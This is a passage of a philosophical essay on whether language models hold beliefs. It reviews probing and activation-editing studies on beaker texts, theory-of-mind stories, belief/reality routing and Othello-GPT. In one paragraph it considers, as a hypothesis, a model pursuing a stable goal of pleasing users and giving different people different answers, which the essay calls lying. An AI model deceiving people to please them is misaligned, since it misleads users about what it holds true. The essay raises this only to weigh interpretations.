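On Dretske's account, the rat's state meets the first requirement, but the experiment gives no sign that it meets the second, because all we know is that the state leads the rat to press a lever. Stich would ask what else the rat could do with the information. For example, if the rat learned separately that the light also meant a door elsewhere was unlocked, would it head for the door?

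The history of a connection can provide evidence for content-relevance. A researcher could train a second rat with food that comes whether or not the light is on, and check that the light does not control its pressing. With a neural network, the researcher could train a second copy on data in which the represented property doesn't help find the right output. If later layers come to depend on the state only in the first copy, that is evidence that they do so because of the information it carries. Training a large model twice would be expensive, but a less expensive test follows the soprano example, where one can vary the sound and the words separately. In a network, replacing activations with those from a differently worded input with the same content should leave the answer unchanged, while equally large changes unrelated to the content should not have the effect predicted from the content.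 This is weaker evidence, since inputs with the same content often have other things in common.

Stich's Chomsky example can be turned into a test for integration with little change. An experimenter could tell a language model to add the word "blue" to its answer if a sentence's subject is plural and "green" if it is singular, then edit the state that registers a plural subject. If the verb changes but the colour word doesn't, the state looks like one of Stich's stored rules. If both change, the state can combine with an instruction the model has only just been given. The experimenter should also test what can change the state. "The sheep" may be singular or plural, so an earlier sentence saying that the farmer owned only one ought to shift the state towards singular. A negative result in either test could again mean only that the model has a second copy of the information.

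Success across many such combinations would also support content-relevance, because chance would be very unlikely to explain why an edit kept producing the results expected from the content. However, neither requirement separates beliefs from desires. A desire for beer also affects behaviour because of its content, and it combines with many different beliefs to produce plans.

### Representations and dispositions to act in language models

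Goldstein and Levinstein apply a wider set of theories to language models in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026). They ask first whether the models represent the world and then whether the models have robust dispositions to act, because nearly every theory of belief and desire involves some combination of the two.

For representation they examine five conditions, drawn from different theories:

- The system has internal states that carry information about the world.
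- These states affect what the system does.
- They do so in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning.
- Their structure mirrors the structure of what they represent, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground.
- They arose through some process of selection, such as evolution.

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models satisfy all five. Their evidence for the first two comes from probes and edits. For structure, they cite Patel and Pavlick's experiment with GPT-3, which had learned only from text. After a few examples that matched names for reds with numerical colour codes, GPT-3 could also match names for blues with their codes. For reasoning, they cite researchers who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku answered questions by combining separately stored facts. They treat training as a form of selection because it keeps the weights that reduce error.

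This evidence is stronger for representation than for belief. One network cited as an example of reasoning learned to add numbers on a circle, as one adds hours on a clock. It found a general method rather than just memorising answers, but it only did addition, so its states may be as isolated as those that register binocular disparity. The combination of stored facts is closer to what Stich had in mind. The argument from selection also falls short of Dretske's requirement that a state be connected to an output because of what the state indicates. Training may favour weights that reduce error without meeting that requirement.

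Goldstein and Levinstein report some failures too. Berglund and colleagues found that models that had learned "A is B" often failed to infer "B is A", and others found that GPT-4o and similar models could not solve simple variants of a logic puzzle about what other people know. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that in such cases the representations may be present but extremely complex and sensitive to context. By Stich's test, a fact that a model can use in only one direction is poorly integrated. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that the conditions come in degrees and that even a robot vacuum cleaner may partly meet some of them, but they think language models meet them much more fully.

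Goldstein and Levinstein reach no firm verdict on whether language models have dispositions to act. A language model mostly produces text, but they see no reason why a person who acted only through text should lack beliefs and desires. They cite experiments with the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other, the responder, either accepts or leaves both with nothing. ChatGPT-3 made higher offers if it had already played the responder, while ChatGPT-4's offers didn't change. Goldstein and Levinstein read such adjustments as a sign that the models can use game theory, but a system merely sensitive to whatever came earlier in its prompt might adjust in the same way.

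Agents that write software provide better evidence, because they can divide a task into parts, test their code and revise a plan that fails. Goldstein and Levinstein raise three difficulties: users set the agents' goals, each session begins without memory of the last, and training may leave competing tendencies rather than a coherent set of desires. The first difficulty seems the least serious, since an employee given a task by a manager can still want to finish it.

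Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability potentially the most serious threat to the claim that a model has beliefs and desires, because a small change in the wording of a question can greatly change what the model does. One possible reply is that each conversation produces a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. Another is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and gives different people different answers without changing what it believes. On the second reply, the inconsistency would be a sign of lying, but without independent evidence of the goal, almost any inconsistency could be explained this way. Instability is a bigger problem for interpretationists, who attribute beliefs on the basis of behaviour, than for representationalists, who can also look inside the model. Even representationalists have to ask whether a state can be a belief if it stops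 guiding behaviour when the prompt changes. Goldstein and Levinstein propose to measure instability by varying the prompts in games and checking whether a model's strategy stays the same.

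## Edited object states in models that read stories

Some of the evidence that language models represent the world comes from short texts about objects. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021), Li, Nye and Andreas decoded the state of each object in a text from a model's activations, edited the activations to change that state, and checked whether the model's next sentences matched the edited state. Later experiments, including those on Othello-GPT, a network trained on the moves of a board game, use the same basic design.

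Li and colleagues asked whether language models learn only which words tend to occur together or also track the situation the words describe. Suppose a chest contains only a key, and you pick up the key. The chest is now empty, although no sentence states this, so it would be inconsistent for someone in the next sentence to take an apple out of it.

### Beakers and text adventures

The experiments used two sets of texts, Alchemy and TextWorld. Each Alchemy text starts by listing the contents of seven beakers, in a fixed form such as "the first beaker has 2 green", and continues with instructions to drain, pour or mix the liquids. TextWorld consists of transcripts of computer-generated adventure games, in which a player walks between rooms, opens containers and picks things up. The models learned to predict the next instruction in Alchemy, and the player's next action and the game's response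 in TextWorld.

The models were BART and T5, two small transformers pretrained on large amounts of general text. Each has an encoder, which turns the text so far into vectors, and a decoder, which writes the continuation from those vectors. In these encoders, unlike in most current language models, a token's vector can depend on later words. The vectors for "the first beaker has 2 green" can therefore change when a later instruction empties that beaker.

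To decode a beaker's final contents, the researchers averaged the vectors over its opening description, which gave a single vector d. They ran each candidate fact, such as "the first beaker has 3 red", through the same encoder and averaged its vectors to get e. The probe picked the candidate with the highest score:

score = e·(Wd + b)

The probe learns W, a grid of weights, and b, a list of constants, from examples. For TextWorld, a similar probe averaged the vectors over every mention of an object. It labelled each possible fact as true, false or unknown, since a player who hasn't opened a drawer may not know what is in it.

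The table gives the percentages of objects and of whole situations for which the probe got every fact right.

| Source of the prediction | Alchemy, objects | Alchemy, situations | TextWorld, objects | TextWorld, situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on T5 | 75.5 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
| Probe on BART | 75.0 | 7.6 | 95.2 | 48.7 |
| Probe on a network with random weights | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
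| Guess that nothing changed | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |
| Guess the most common final state | 32.4 | 0.0 | 81.8 | 1.8 |

The low scores for whole situations in Alchemy are less bad than they look, because the probe has to get all seven beakers right. A probe that correctly identifies the state of a single beaker 75.5 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would get all seven right about 14 per cent of the time (0.755⁷ ≈ 0.14), which is roughly T5's score.

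The small lead over the random network on single beakers is more worrying, probably because it arises from beakers often keeping their original contents, which then appear in the words the probe reads. The beakers that changed are more informative. BART's probe was right about 55 per cent of these, whereas guessing that nothing changed would always be wrong. Li and colleagues also trained a more powerful decoder to write out the whole situation from BART's vectors. It succeeded for 53.5 per cent of Alchemy texts, and for none when the vectors came from a random network, so the linear probe had missed a good deal of information.

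### Emptying a second beaker

Li and colleagues wrote pairs of texts with the same opening. One text ended by draining beaker 1 and the other by draining beaker 2. They encoded both texts, then replaced the first text's vectors for the opening description of beaker 2 with those from the second text. This interchange intervention produces an encoding that matches no text the model had read. If the vectors represent the beakers' contents, the mixed encoding should represent both beakers as empty, and the decoder should stop writing instructions that use either.

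The swap raised the share of instructions consistent with both beakers being empty from 37.9 to 75.4 per cent for T5 and from 20.4 to 57.7 per cent for BART. It mostly preserved the state of beaker 1. The share of instructions consistent with that beaker being empty fell from 93 to about 87 per cent for T5 and from 96 to about 87 per cent for BART.

These are large effects in the predicted direction, but they don't show that the copied vectors meant "beaker 2 is empty". The vectors could have encoded that someone had just drained beaker 2, or only a tendency to leave it out of the next instruction. A stronger test would copy the description of a beaker that someone had drained and then refilled. Its history would still include the draining, but the model should now be more likely to write an instruction to pour from it. Li and colleagues also note that their interventions don't show whether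 a model's mistakes in writing come from mistakes in the underlying state. We would need to know this to call the state a misrepresentation.

Later researchers have tried to work out how models keep such records. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, observe that studies of the mechanism in ordinary pretrained models had dealt with facts that don't change, such as an apple that stays in Box 1. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) proposes a mechanism by which large models track facts that do change. The ability doesn't seem to require a large model. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) reports it in models with fewer than a billion parameters, which is also the size range of BART and T5.

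### Belief, supposition or a record of the story

When T5 stops generating instructions to pour from beaker 2, that doesn't necessarily mean it believes beaker 2 is empty, because the beaker exists only in the text. Someone reading a novel also keeps track of who has the key, and would be puzzled if the wrong character unlocked the door, without believing that the key exists.

A reader can take several attitudes to the same sentence. Someone who reads it in a reliable newspaper will probably believe it, someone doing a logic puzzle will suppose it until the puzzle ends, and a proofreader may only keep track of it to check later pages for contradictions. All three would object to an instruction to pour from an empty beaker, so Li and colleagues' experiment can't distinguish these attitudes. The accuracy of the decoded states can't distinguish them either, because the researchers scored the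 states against the story rather than the world.

An experimenter who wants to separate content from attitude needs a text with a claim that the reader shouldn't accept even within the story. Psychologists have long used such stories with children. In the Sally-Anne test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. A child who correctly says that Sally will look in the basket knows that the marble is in the box, but has also represented it as being in the basket, at least as part of representing what Sally thinks.

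### How a language model keeps track of Bob and Carla

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced what happens inside a model when it answers questions about characters' beliefs. In one of the simple stories they wrote for their dataset, CausalToM, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model should answer "beer" when asked what Bob believes the bottle contains, and "unknown" when asked what he believes the cup contains, unless the story adds that Bob can see what Carla does. The main experiments used the open model Llama-3-70B-Instruct, on stories whose questions it had answered correctly.

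Prakash and colleagues call the mechanism they found a lookback. It works rather like a cloakroom ticket. The attendant tears the ticket in two, pins one half to the coat and gives the other to the guest, who hands it in later to get the coat back. The model's tickets consist of information about order. For a question about Bob's bottle, the steps are as follows:

1. The model tags each person, container and drink by its order of appearance. Bob, the bottle and the beer get tag 1, and Carla, the cup and the coffee get tag 2.
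2. It copies the tags for Bob and the bottle to the vector for "beer", next to the beer's own tag.
3. When the question mentions Bob and the bottle, it copies their tags to the last token of the prompt.
4. Attention matches these two sets of copies and brings the beer's tag to the last token. This is the binding lookback.
5. Attention then uses the beer's tag to fetch the word "beer". This is the answer lookback.

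The best evidence for step 5 is an edit that makes the model give an answer that is wrong for both stories. Suppose the question is about Carla's cup, and the answer in the original story is coffee. In a second story, Carla acts before Bob and fills the cup with tea, so the answer is tea. When the researchers copied the last token's vector from the second story's run into the original run at any layer from 34 to 52, the model answered "beer". The copied vector carried tag 1 because tea was the earlier drink in the second story, and in the original story tag 1 belongs to beer. When they copied the vector after layer 56, the model answered "tea" because it had already retrieved the word itself.

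The researchers tested the earlier steps in similar ways. Swapping the vectors for the two drinks at layers 33 to 38 redirected the model to the other drink. The model finds the drink by matching two pieces of information, both of which come from the tags on the people and containers. Changing those tags should therefore make no difference, because the two pieces will still match. When the researchers changed the tags but held the vectors for the drinks fixed, only one piece changed, and the answer reliably switched. An edit that merely disrupted the model would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

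Another lookback handles the sentences about who can see whom. The researchers took a story in which Bob can't see Carla and copied in activations from one in which he can. Copying the vectors of the visibility sentence changed the model's answer from "unknown" to "coffee", but only at layers 10 to 23. Copying the vectors of the question and answer tokens did so only after layer 31. Between these two ranges, the researchers had to copy both sets of vectors to change the answer, as one would expect if the model had already made two matching markers but not yet used one to find the other. They couldn't establish what this lookback retrieves, though they suspect it is Carla's tag, which would lead the model to what she did.

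Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, a much larger model, showed the same pattern. In preliminary tests on another set of stories, BigToM, the answer lookback also appeared at similar layers, but quite different directions in the activations carried the tags. The same algorithm may therefore work for both sets of stories even though a single decoding method would not, which is a problem for the uniformity standard.

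All this shows that the model links drinks to characters in an orderly way. It is weaker evidence about attitude, because nobody in the basic CausalToM stories is mistaken. Bob knows what is in the bottle but not what is in the cup, so "beer" is both what he believes the bottle contains and what it actually contains. The researchers also asked only about the characters' beliefs, but testing whether a model keeps an attributed belief separate from the facts of the story requires asking about both.

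### One cup, two colours

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, gave models texts in which Anna believes the cup is blue but it is really red. They had the models complete "Anna thinks the cup is", "In fact the cup is" or "The cup is", and varied the order of the two clauses so that a model couldn't succeed by repeating the last colour. Small models struggled with related tasks, but models with 7 billion parameters or more could do this one, in most cases after seeing a few worked examples. When the question was about Anna, these larger models gave the colour she believed 82 to 100 per cent of the time and the real colour at most 3 per cent of the time.

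To find where a model stores the colour, the researchers trained a search procedure to pick out a few directions in its activations. Copying the activations from another text along only those directions was meant to change the model's answer to that text's colour. The researchers ran the search on questions about Anna, then used the directions it found to edit the answers to questions about reality. On a scale where 1 means as much control as over the questions used in the search, the directions scored 0.95 in Qwen2.5-14B, 0.89 in Mistral-7B and 0.87 in OLMo-2-7B, while random directions scored about 0.03. So the models seem to store a believed colour and a real colour in the same format, which Steele and colleagues call a value slot.

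The colour the model gives depends on another set of directions at the end of the question, which the researchers call a router, rather than on the slot. To show this, they took part of the activations from a text about someone's belief involving a different object and colour, such as Ben's belief that a hat is green, and inserted it at the end of a question that would normally get the answer "red". The model answered "blue", the colour Anna believed the cup to be, rather than "green", as it would have if the inserted part had carried a colour. This happened in every case in all three models. Inserting the matching part from a text about reality changed "blue" to "red".

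Steele and colleagues also removed the router directions from ordinary runs, without inserting anything, to check whether these edits force the models into behaviour they would never normally show. In OLMo-2-7B, accuracy fell from 96 per cent to zero on questions about Anna and from 100 to 2 per cent on questions about reality, while removing random directions had almost no effect. In the Qwen models, however, inserting the belief router into a question that was already about Anna partly disrupted the answer, which a perfect switch would have left alone. The texts also follow only a few templates.

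A model can also reach the slot from a text that reports Anna's belief or by inferring the belief from what she saw. When the researchers changed which painter a character had seen, the model attributed a different colour to that character in about 99 per cent of cases, whereas beliefs that the text reported hardly changed. Yet directions found using one kind of belief largely controlled the other, which is modest evidence of the integration that Stich expects of beliefs.

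Suppose a researcher finds the directions that hold "blue", replaces "blue" with "green", and sees the model's answer about Anna's belief change to "green". The state has causal efficacy, and its effect is the one its content would lead us to expect. But before the edit the model was answering "red" about the actual cup, so the original state was not a belief that the cup was blue. A proposition can be represented without being believed, since anyone who understands that Anna thinks the cup is blue has to represent the cup as blue somehow, and so does anyone who denies that it is blue or wonders whether it is. Steele and colleagues mention Herrmann and Levinstein's standards but take no position on whether anything they found meets those standards.

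### Does the routing supply the attitude?

A defender of machine belief could accept all this and reply that the belief lies in how the model uses a representation, rather than in the representation itself or the value slot. Representationalists sometimes say that to believe something is to have a representation of it in one's "belief box". The box stands for a role in thought and action, not a part of the brain, and the same representation could appear in a "desire box" instead. On this view, the model believes that the cup is red because the reality router selects "red", and it merely attributes "blue" to Anna because the belief router selects that.

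The results give this reply some support. The reality router makes a real difference to the model's answers, and the two routers are largely separate, since neither could perform more than a small part of the other's function. Given only the prompt "The cup is", the models also answered with the real colour 75 to 100 per cent of the time, as one would expect if they treat reality as the default.

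However, the routers may be separating contents rather than attitudes. "Anna believes the cup is blue" and "the cup is red" are both true in the story, and a model could believe both, suppose both, or keep a record of both. The companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), supports this reading. It covers paintings, films, dreams, hypothetical cases and the past as well as beliefs. Directions that controlled which colour a model gave for one kind of context also worked for others, with scores of 0.71 to 0.89 across three families of models. If a cup was blue yesterday and is red today, a reader who believes the story believes both facts and assigns them to different days. A mechanism that handles "yesterday" in much the same way as "Anna believes" is more likely to track where a colour applies than to express the model's own attitude to it. This evidence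 isn't decisive, because the shared directions still preserve some differences between kinds of context. The models were also small, at around 3 billion parameters, and models of that size had trouble keeping belief and reality apart in the researchers' other experiments.

Another problem is that "in reality" here means only in reality according to the text. The colours in these experiments were arbitrary, so the models had no independent view about them. A better test would use a claim the model has good reason to reject. Suppose the text states that in reality Paris is in Germany, though Anna believes it is in France. The reality router may well lead the model to complete "In fact Paris is in" with "Germany". The user then mentions a real trip to Paris and asks which phrasebook to pack. If the model recommends French, the router selected what was true in the story, and the model's view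 of the world is represented elsewhere. If it recommends German, the claim has at least spread beyond the story, and the reply looks stronger.

The phrasebook question is also about whether the selected value guides decisions. In their belief experiments, Steele and colleagues measured only which colour a model named, and they say they did not test predictions about action. The companion paper goes a little further, using a rule that assigned objects to recipients by colour. The researchers found that the directions that changed the recipient a model inferred were separate from those that changed the colour it reported. A belief that the cup is red should normally affect both the reported colour and the inferred recipient. But the separation doesn't rule out a common belief, because a model might use one stored fact through several channels, just as people use different processes to state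 a fact and to draw conclusions from it.

To test the reply directly, a researcher would have to edit the router and look for effects on something other than the answer to a question about colour. Suppose Anna wrongly thinks a red cup is blue, and an agent has to replace every cup that isn't red. If routing determines what the agent takes to be true, inserting the belief router should make it replace the cup. If routing only determines how the agent completes a sentence, the agent will say "blue" but leave the cup alone. As in the umbrella test, the researcher should also reverse the goal, so that the agent has to replace only red cups. The same edit should then make it leave the cup alone.

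The distinction between a record and a belief matters more for agents, because they often learn about their surroundings by reading. The sentence "the server is down" could come from a system log or from a short story the agent was asked to proofread. The agent may well store the sentence in the same format in both cases, and editing it could change the agent's answers about either text. A difference would appear only if the agent tried to restart the server after reading the log but not after reading the story. If the same edit stopped the agent from restarting the server after it read the log, that would be evidence that the agent was treating the log as information about the world it acts in.

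## Edited board positions in Othello-GPT

A sentence about a server can come from a log or from a story, but Othello-GPT's input is never anything except a list of moves in a board game. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained this small transformer to find out whether a network that only predicts the next item in a sequence would come to represent the process that produces the sequence. They decoded the position on the board from its activations, changed one square, and checked whether the network now predicted moves that were legal on the changed board. (Kenneth Li led this work. Belinda Li led the beaker experiments.)

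### A network trained on legal moves

In Othello, two players take turns to place a disc on an 8-by-8 board, which starts with two black and two white discs in the centre. A legal move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A player with no legal move has to pass. Because a disc can change colour many times, a list of the squares the players chose doesn't directly show who now holds which square. Anyone predicting legal moves from the list has to work that out or find some substitute for it.

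Othello-GPT has eight layers and one token for each of the 60 squares outside the centre. Nothing in its input indicates that there is a board, or that C4 is next to B4. Li and colleagues trained one copy on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on championship games. In the random games every legal move was equally likely, so the first copy's best possible prediction was to give each legal move the same probability.

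The first copy's most probable move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 5.17 per cent for the championship copy and 93.29 per cent for an untrained network. To check that the network wasn't just repeating memorised games, the researchers trained another copy without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. That copy's error rate on test games was 0.02 per cent.

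### Flipping a disc

The researchers first trained linear probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. These were wrong about at least 20 per cent of squares, not much better than the 27 per cent error of similar probes on an untrained network. They then tried a probe with an extra layer:

p = softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂h))

W₁ and W₂ are grids of weights, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. In the best layer, this probe was wrong about 1.7 per cent of squares. Its error was 9.4 per cent on the championship copy and never fell below 25 per cent on an untrained network.

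A probe this flexible raises a doubt, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts briefly: perhaps the probe computed the board, rather than the network. The editing experiment helps with this because it measures what the network does next. To change one square, the researchers adjusted h in small steps:

h′ = h − α ∂L/∂h

L measures how far the probe's reading is from the desired board, which differs from the real board by one square. The gradient ∂L/∂h points in the direction that increases L fastest, so a step in the opposite direction brings the reading closer to the desired board.

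The researchers edited only the vector for the latest move, starting at the fourth layer. Editing one layer was unlikely to be enough, because later layers also use information from earlier moves, which the edit does not change. In one published example, a disc they had flipped returned to its old colour in the next layer. They therefore repeated the edit after each layer until the last.

The score compares the legal moves on the edited board with the same number of the network's most probable moves. It is the number of illegal moves included plus the number of legal moves left out. If the edited board has eight legal moves and the network's top eight include seven of them, one illegal move is included and one legal move is left out, so the score is 2. Comparing this score with the score for unedited activations shows how much difference the edit makes.

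On 1,000 boards that legal play could reach, the edit reduced the average number of errors per board from 2.68 to 0.12. Whenever the network wrongly includes a move, it also omits a correct one, so a board with any error has at least two. After the edit, the network therefore erred on at most about 60 of the 1,000 boards. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

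The impossible boards are the better evidence, because the network still predicted the moves that would be legal on them, which it could not have learned to do by matching whole positions to moves. An edit that only disturbed the computation, or made one favoured move more likely, would be unlikely to produce the right set of moves on so many different boards, so this is good evidence that the state has its effects because of what it represents.

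### "Mine" and "yours"

A year later, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the probe hadn't needed its extra layer. The network represents each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" classified about 99.6 per cent of squares correctly in the best layer, whereas those for black, white and empty reached at most about 75 per cent.

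The earlier linear probes failed because the players alternate. A black disc is "mine" on black's turn and "yours" on white's, so a direction that indicates black after one move indicates white after the next. A linear probe uses the same weights on every turn, so it can't adjust for this switch, but a probe with an extra layer can.

The discovery also made the edit much simpler. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to h at each layer, with no repeated steps. Flipping a disc this way lowered the average score from 2.72 to 0.10, and erasing one lowered it from 2.73 to 0.02. They describe this as altering the model's "belief state of the board", but they don't argue for the word "belief".

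This history is awkward for the uniformity standard. Herrmann and Levinstein would fail a state if a researcher had to reverse its sign from one case to the next, and Othello-GPT's representations of discs seemed to fail in that way in 2022. They passed in 2023 because researchers had found a better description of what the network represents. The network was the same, since Nanda and colleagues used the weights that Li and colleagues had released.

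Later researchers have mostly confirmed and extended these results. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including versions of Mistral and LLaMA-2, and found that the models learned similar features of the board. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) describes work on chess in which editing the decoded pieces predictably shifted move probabilities.

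*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tests the probes against the simple guess that every disc still has the colour it was placed with. This guess ignores flips but is right about much of the board. The linear probe closes 92 per cent of the remaining gap to perfect accuracy, so it isn't just reading off the list of moves.

The same re-check found that the network's predicted move was legal in 99.94 per cent of positions, but in only 98.67 per cent of those that followed a pass, which the input doesn't mark. Checking only the top prediction misses some errors. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, added up the probability the network gives to all illegal moves and found that it rises during the game, reaching 7.1 per cent by move 58.

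### Many local rules

Decoding and editing the board doesn't show how the network computes it. Othello-GPT can't do this exactly as a player would, by holding a position in mind and updating it after each move. Nanda and colleagues point out that this would take as many layers as a game has moves, and Othello-GPT has eight layers.

Othello-GPT instead seems to do something much messier. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a unit that Lin and colleagues had found the year before. It roughly follows this rule: if a player has just moved at A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, shift B4, C4 and D4 towards that player. The rule is often right, but it isn't a rule of Othello. If B4 already belongs to that player and C4 to the opponent, the move doesn't trap C4, and other parts of the network have to counteract the unit.

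Singh and colleagues looked for such rules automatically by training a decision tree for each unit, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board that predicts the unit's activation. In the sixth of the eight layers, the trees predicted activation well for 913 of 2,048 units. Many of the units respond to a pattern that makes a particular move legal, such as an empty square followed diagonally by an opponent's disc and then one's own.

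To test whether these units affect the network's predictions, the researchers set the ones that respond to a given pattern to zero. For squares outside the middle of the board, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34 per cent of positions where that pattern made the move legal, compared with 8 per cent where a different pattern did. The effect is specific but far from complete, so the network must have other ways of reaching the same prediction. Singh and colleagues also cite work by Maar on circuits that carry changes of ownership across many moves and don't fit the description of local rules.

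The local rules that detect legal moves give no reason to deny that the network represents the board, because they take the state of the squares as their input. If anything, they show how the network uses the decoded board. Local rules for working out the board are more of a challenge, but beliefs can come from imperfect cues. Human vision relies on cues that are only usually right, and people still believe what they see. The rules matter more for reliability, since they can fail on rare positions where their errors don't cancel.

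A more serious difficulty is that the network may sometimes bypass its board representation. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer at which their probes read every square correctly with the first layer at which the network's legal moves were all correct. From about the middle of the game, the moves were often correct at an earlier layer than the board. When few squares are empty, most of them may be legal moves, so a cruder calculation may be enough. Yet editing the board representation late in the game still changed the predictions as expected, with an average error of 0.11 compared with 1.99 for no edit. The representation therefore influences the output late in the game, but it may not be the main influence.

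### Two openings that lead to the same board

If a network tracks the board, it should treat a position the same way however the game got there. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a test of coherence. It treats Othello as a state machine, with a finite number of states and fixed rules for how each move changes the state.

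The test has two parts, compression and distinction. For compression, the researchers find two sequences of moves that end in the same position. They have the network generate continuations of the first and check that it also accepts each one after the second. Accepting a move means giving it a probability above 1 per cent. If the network rejects even one continuation, the pair fails. For distinction, they take two sequences that end in different positions and check whether the network identifies the continuations that are legal after only one of them.

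The continuations have to be long, because very different positions can allow the same next move. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that keeps no record of the game and picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

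The two copies of Othello-GPT got very different results:

| Network | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Trained on championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |

Precision is the share of the network's distinctions that are correct, and recall is the share of the real distinctions that it makes.

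The test is somewhat unfair to the championship copy, which scored zero even though a probe could read about 90 per cent of its squares. That copy was trained to predict what experts play, not what the rules allow. An opening may contain information about the players, such as their skill, and a predictor could reasonably use that information even if it tracked the board perfectly. It could also leave out legal moves that no expert would make, which would lower its recall.

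In a second experiment, which is harder to explain away, Vafa and colleagues had each network play out games and occasionally replaced its move with a random legal one. When they replaced 1 per cent of moves, the copy trained on championship games finished only 66 per cent of games without an illegal move, and when they replaced 10 per cent, it finished 5 per cent. The copy trained on random games finished at least 97 per cent at every replacement rate. A network that has computed the position should still play legally after an unusual move, whatever it predicts experts would do.

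The researchers found the same weakness in networks trained on taxi routes through Manhattan. A network trained on shortest routes almost always chose a legal turn, and a linear probe read the taxi's current intersection correctly 91 per cent of the time, but the network scored only 0.10 on compression. When the researchers replaced a tenth of its turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest, the share of valid routes fell from 99 to 6 per cent. A network trained on random walks held up much better but still scored only 0.50 on compression. The street map the researchers reconstructed from its routes had streets running in impossible directions.

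Coherence in this sense is close to Herrmann and Levinstein's demand that a reading stay the same under rewording, since two openings that reach one position are rather like two sentences that describe one scene. It differs from coherence in a set of credences. The probe's probabilities for "mine", "yours" and "empty" add up to 1, but softmax guarantees that for any input, so their sum is not evidence about the network. Vafa and colleagues' test looks only at outputs, so it doesn't check whether the decoded board is the same after both openings.

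### A minimal belief or a state variable

The Othello-GPT model trained on random games does very well on accuracy and causal efficacy, and about as well as possible on Vafa and colleagues' version of coherence. The case for uniformity is weaker, because the probes read only one kind of fact, who holds a square, in one game.

*MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) comes closest to a test of uniformity. It trained single networks on two games at once. In one variant, only the outermost trapped discs change colour. In another, trapped discs disappear. Directions from probes trained on ordinary Othello could edit the board in either variant nearly as well as directions from probes trained on that variant. When the second game was ordinary Othello with the names of the squares scrambled, the two sets of directions looked unrelated, but a single rotation of the activations aligned them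 almost exactly. This is impressive, but all of these games involve discs on the same 64 squares, so they differ from each other much less than cities differ from job applicants.

The use standard is the hardest for Othello-GPT to meet, because the network predicts legal moves and doesn't try to win. A player who believes that a corner is open will take it if she wants to win, and avoid it if she is letting a child beat her. The network has no such choice of goals for its board state to combine with. Even the championship copy, whose predictions depend on much more of the board than legality requires, only predicts the moves of people who were trying to win, and its board state is less coherent than the other copy's.

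On one view, the network has a minimal belief about the board. The decoded state is nearly always right, and when it is wrong, the network picks the moves that would be legal if it were right. The states of different squares also combine, since a move's legality depends on several of them together. A flipped disc even tends to revert in the next layer, which looks a little like correction by evidence, though later layers may just be recomputing the board from the moves. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) applies a similarly generous standard to understanding, and treats the network as an agent system with an internal model of the game. On this view, the lack of a goal reflects how little the network does and doesn't rule out belief, since a creature with one task could still have beliefs about it.

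The other view is that the board representation is a state variable, like the position a chess program keeps in memory, and that we don't yet have reason to call it a belief. We only know what it does in one task, so it could be as isolated as the states that register binocular disparity. We also have no evidence that the network believes the position rather than supposing it, because it never has to represent a position without acting on it. Saying "it believes E6 is black" predicts its moves no better than saying "the state for E6 is set to black".

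The second verdict seems better supported for now, but an experiment could change that. A researcher could train a network on games between programs that play to win and games between programs that play to lose, with a token at the start of each game marking which kind it is. She could then edit the activations to flip a disc on the represented board, making a corner move legal. Corners are valuable in Othello because a disc there can't be captured. If the edit made the corner a likely choice in games played to win but not in games played to lose, the same board state would be guiding different moves depending on the aim.

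## Intervention tests passed by untrained networks

The experiments on beakers, cups and Othello boards all rest on the inference that if editing a state changes the output as predicted, the network was presumably already using that state. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) got predicted changes from networks with random weights by training a second network to determine what each edit should change. The random networks had learned nothing, so they can't have been using any such state.

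### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction defines precisely what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm. The researcher writes down an algorithm with named intermediate variables and proposes which part of the network's activations holds each one. The algorithm describes the network correctly if changing a variable in the algorithm and making the matching change to the activations always produce the same answer. The test for a carried digit in addition was a simple case of this.

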